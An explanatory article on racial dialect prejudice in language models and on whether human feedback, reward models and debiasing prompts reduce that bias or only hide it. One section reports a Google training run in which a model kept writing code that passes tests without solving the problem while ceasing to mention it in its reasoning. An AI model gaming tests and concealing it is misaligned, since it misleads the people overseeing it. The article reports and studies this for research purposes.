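For example, if "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Because both texts have the same meaning, a consistent difference must come from the dialect. The researchers also ran the test on unmatched tweets, which is less rigorous but closer to real use, and got similar results.

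The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than Americans' views of Black people in any of the studies. When the prompt named Black people directly, most of the models produced associations more positive than those in any of the studies.

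Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No real court would decide a case on a tweet, so these results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but not how often it would in practice.

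The researchers tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts containing random errors, and found that a general tendency to respond badly to unusual English could not adequately explain the results.

### What feedback changed

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained with it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

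| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The gap between the rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08 because the open statements improved, while the prejudice against the dialect did not measurably increase. The wider gap is why the paper describes feedback as making the discrepancy worse.

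The comparison also doesn't prove that feedback had no effect on that prejudice. Results varied enough across the nine prompts that an improvement of about half a point is still possible, though not one as large as the 0.83 in the first row. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in other parts of its training.

Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the training texts and raters mark it down. Far fewer people know that a dialect can trigger the same stereotypes, and common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Raters also have the same difficulty as people who review loan decisions one at a time, because they can't tell from a single answer that the same message in standard English would have received a better one.

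Larger models are no solution. They were better than smaller ones at processing African American English, but they showed more prejudice against its speakers.

### Do newer models show the same prejudice?

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs. Their developers had trained all three models to avoid racist text. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

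When the models rated the tweets one at a time, the standard English versions got better ratings on nearly every trait. Most differences were small or moderate. On a common scale of effect size, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, the difference for "articulation" was between 0.59 and 0.69. When the models saw both versions side by side, most differences grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Employers who rank candidates with a model are using it to make this kind of comparison, so tests on single texts may underestimate the harm.

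The study contradicts Hofmann and colleagues on one point. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side ratings it increased the bias in two of the three models. But naming a dialect is different from naming a race, and these models rated the tweets, not their authors. Feedback may have improved models' descriptions of Black people without improving their ratings of the dialect.

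*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, September 2026) reported a test of ten models that anyone can download. The test used 260 of the tweet pairs and added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked the models to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, and about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. The last result suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race.

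These effects are small, only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji got by changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Some don't look like stereotypes, since African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable descriptions of a roommate. The models were also worst at predicting African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result.

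The two 2026 studies show that dialect prejudice persists in models that have had corrective training. They do not show how much of it the training removed, because neither compared a model before and after human feedback. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of that year.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried supplying the examples that ordinary feedback lacks. They trained Llama on about 1,600 of the pairs to give the African American English version the rating it had given the standard one. When the model rated new tweets separately, the difference between dialects shrank for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. In this test, the examples did not teach the model to treat the dialects equally in general, though more examples or a larger model might work better.

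### Bias in the reward model

Feedback can also add prejudice, because the reward model may be biased. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for their standard English counterparts. The reward models also frequently gave the African American English texts lower scores. Training a language model on these scores can steer it away from the dialect.

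*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces the problem to the filters that developers use to clean training text, which remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, so models train on few good examples of it before feedback begins.

Reward models are also difficult to correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five of them, including one that topped a leading ranking. They did not test for prejudice against social groups, but their findings on answer length illustrate the difficulty. They gave the reward models wrong answers to maths problems, correct answers averaging 171 words, and longer correct answers averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the long answers. The developers of several newer ones had selected training data to prevent this, but their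 models penalised long answers, sometimes scoring a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

All five reward models also gave higher scores to answers that sounded confident. When the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced both biases with mean projection, for example by removing the average difference between hedged and direct answers from the reward model's representations. The reward models performed no worse overall, but the method didn't work well on the tendency to reward agreement with the user or on preferences for particular models' writing styles. They expect fairness to be one of the harder cases but have not tested this.

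### A penalty on what the model writes

An accident at Google, unrelated to social bias, shows how a penalty can change what a model writes about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a small experimental run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

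During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs increased in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

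The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts.

A shortcut earns a high score, so training favours a model that keeps using it but stops mentioning it. Unlike a shortcut, prejudice against a dialect earns no reward unless the reward model has the same prejudice, so human feedback is more likely to leave it unchanged than to teach the model to hide it. In both cases, the improvement people see is misleading.

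### Does bias carry over when people use a model?

A bias that remains in a model after feedback might not affect how it does the tasks people give it. Earlier studies mostly found only a weak link between bias in a model and bias in how it did later tasks. But they looked at smaller models that researchers had retrained for a task, and often measured the two kinds of bias differently.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) calculated how much more often four language models linked each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she". They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, like "The mechanic phoned the secretary because she was late". They did the calculation first from the raw probabilities of the next words, and then by giving the models a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94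 in all four models.

A high correlation means the model links the same occupations with men or women as before, even if the amount of bias has changed. In the larger Llama model, average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked a direct question, but the correlation was still 0.94.

The researchers then tried prompts designed to reduce bias. Asking the smaller Llama model to explain possible stereotypes or reconsider its answer raised its average bias from 28% to 29% or 30%. Two other approaches had more effect. One replaces key terms with neutral placeholders, then asks again with the original terms. The other states the opposite stereotype, such as that all drummers are women. The table shows the correlation with the model's original bias.

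| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Opposite stereotypes | −0.62 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 0.87 |

Neutral placeholders cut the smaller Llama model's average bias to about 6%, but they barely changed the pattern in Mistral and Falcon. Opposite stereotypes produced negative correlations in three models, so jobs the model had linked with men now tended to go to women, and vice versa. The reversed bias was weaker than the original in the smaller Llama model. No single prompt removed the link between gender and job in all four models.

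Prompts can still help in some cases. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that debiasing instructions improved accuracy by 5.9% on questions about social groups but reduced it by 4.4% on questions that involve judging probabilities.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests and good answers. Instruction tuning is related to human feedback but does not require anyone to compare answers. The average bias fell slightly, from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon. Its pattern was almost unchanged, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

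### Neurons that prevent biased answers

A model may also contain both a stereotype and a mechanism that keeps the stereotype out of its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, looked for such a mechanism using questions that can't be answered from the information given. In one, Daniel and Susan both get difficult maths questions in an interview. When asked who is good at maths, the model should say that it can't tell.

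For each kind of stereotype, such as age or gender, the researchers took ten questions that a model had answered correctly and ten that it had answered with the stereotype. They then searched for neurons whose influence was similar within each set but different between the two. A neuron here is one column of the matrices that control how the model combines information from different parts of a text. The neurons they found held less than 2% of the model's parameters. Switching them off reduced correct answers from 71% to 5% in Mistral and from 67% to 2% in Llama 3. Switching off randomly chosen neurons left correct answers at 63% in Mistral and 60% in Llama 3.

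This fits the idea that training adds restraint without removing the stereotypes. But any answer that names a person counts as wrong on the test, even one that goes against the stereotype. The neurons might therefore control how readily a model answers "can't tell" in general, and a model without them might just guess.

The researchers also retrained only these neurons on questions of the same type. They report that the models then gave fairer answers in open-ended writing, under attempts to trick them, and on tests of implicit bias, although the training had included none of these. Ordinary retraining on the same material made the open-ended answers 1.4% to 4.5% worse.

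### How far can a correction spread?

That last result is the strongest evidence here that correcting a model can reduce bias in cases it wasn't trained on. However, the models learned from questions with known answers, not from people's preferences between two answers.

In one clear success for human feedback, GPT-3.5's associations with Black people improved sharply on a list of adjectives from psychology that is unlikely to have been part of its feedback training. Users who ask about Black people benefit from that improvement, even if other prejudice remains in the model. But unlike a tweet in dialect, a prompt that names a race resembles the cases in which raters would notice racism.

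High scores on newer tests are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues gave three models questions about social groups that, like the one about Daniel and Susan, lacked the facts needed to answer them. The models were right on 83% to 91% of them and showed almost no stereotyping, but they also refused to answer many. Declining to judge is reasonable when the facts are missing, but an employer who asks a model to rank two candidates wants a choice. Kondapally and colleagues found the largest differences in such side-by-side ratings.

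Developers could test whether feedback can remove a prejudice or only improve the measure that guided it. They could save a copy of a model before feedback and train two versions from it. Raters for one version would compare ordinary answers, while raters for the other would also see how the model treats the same request in two dialects. They could then test both versions and the saved copy on side-by-side decisions about people who write in a third dialect that no rater had seen.
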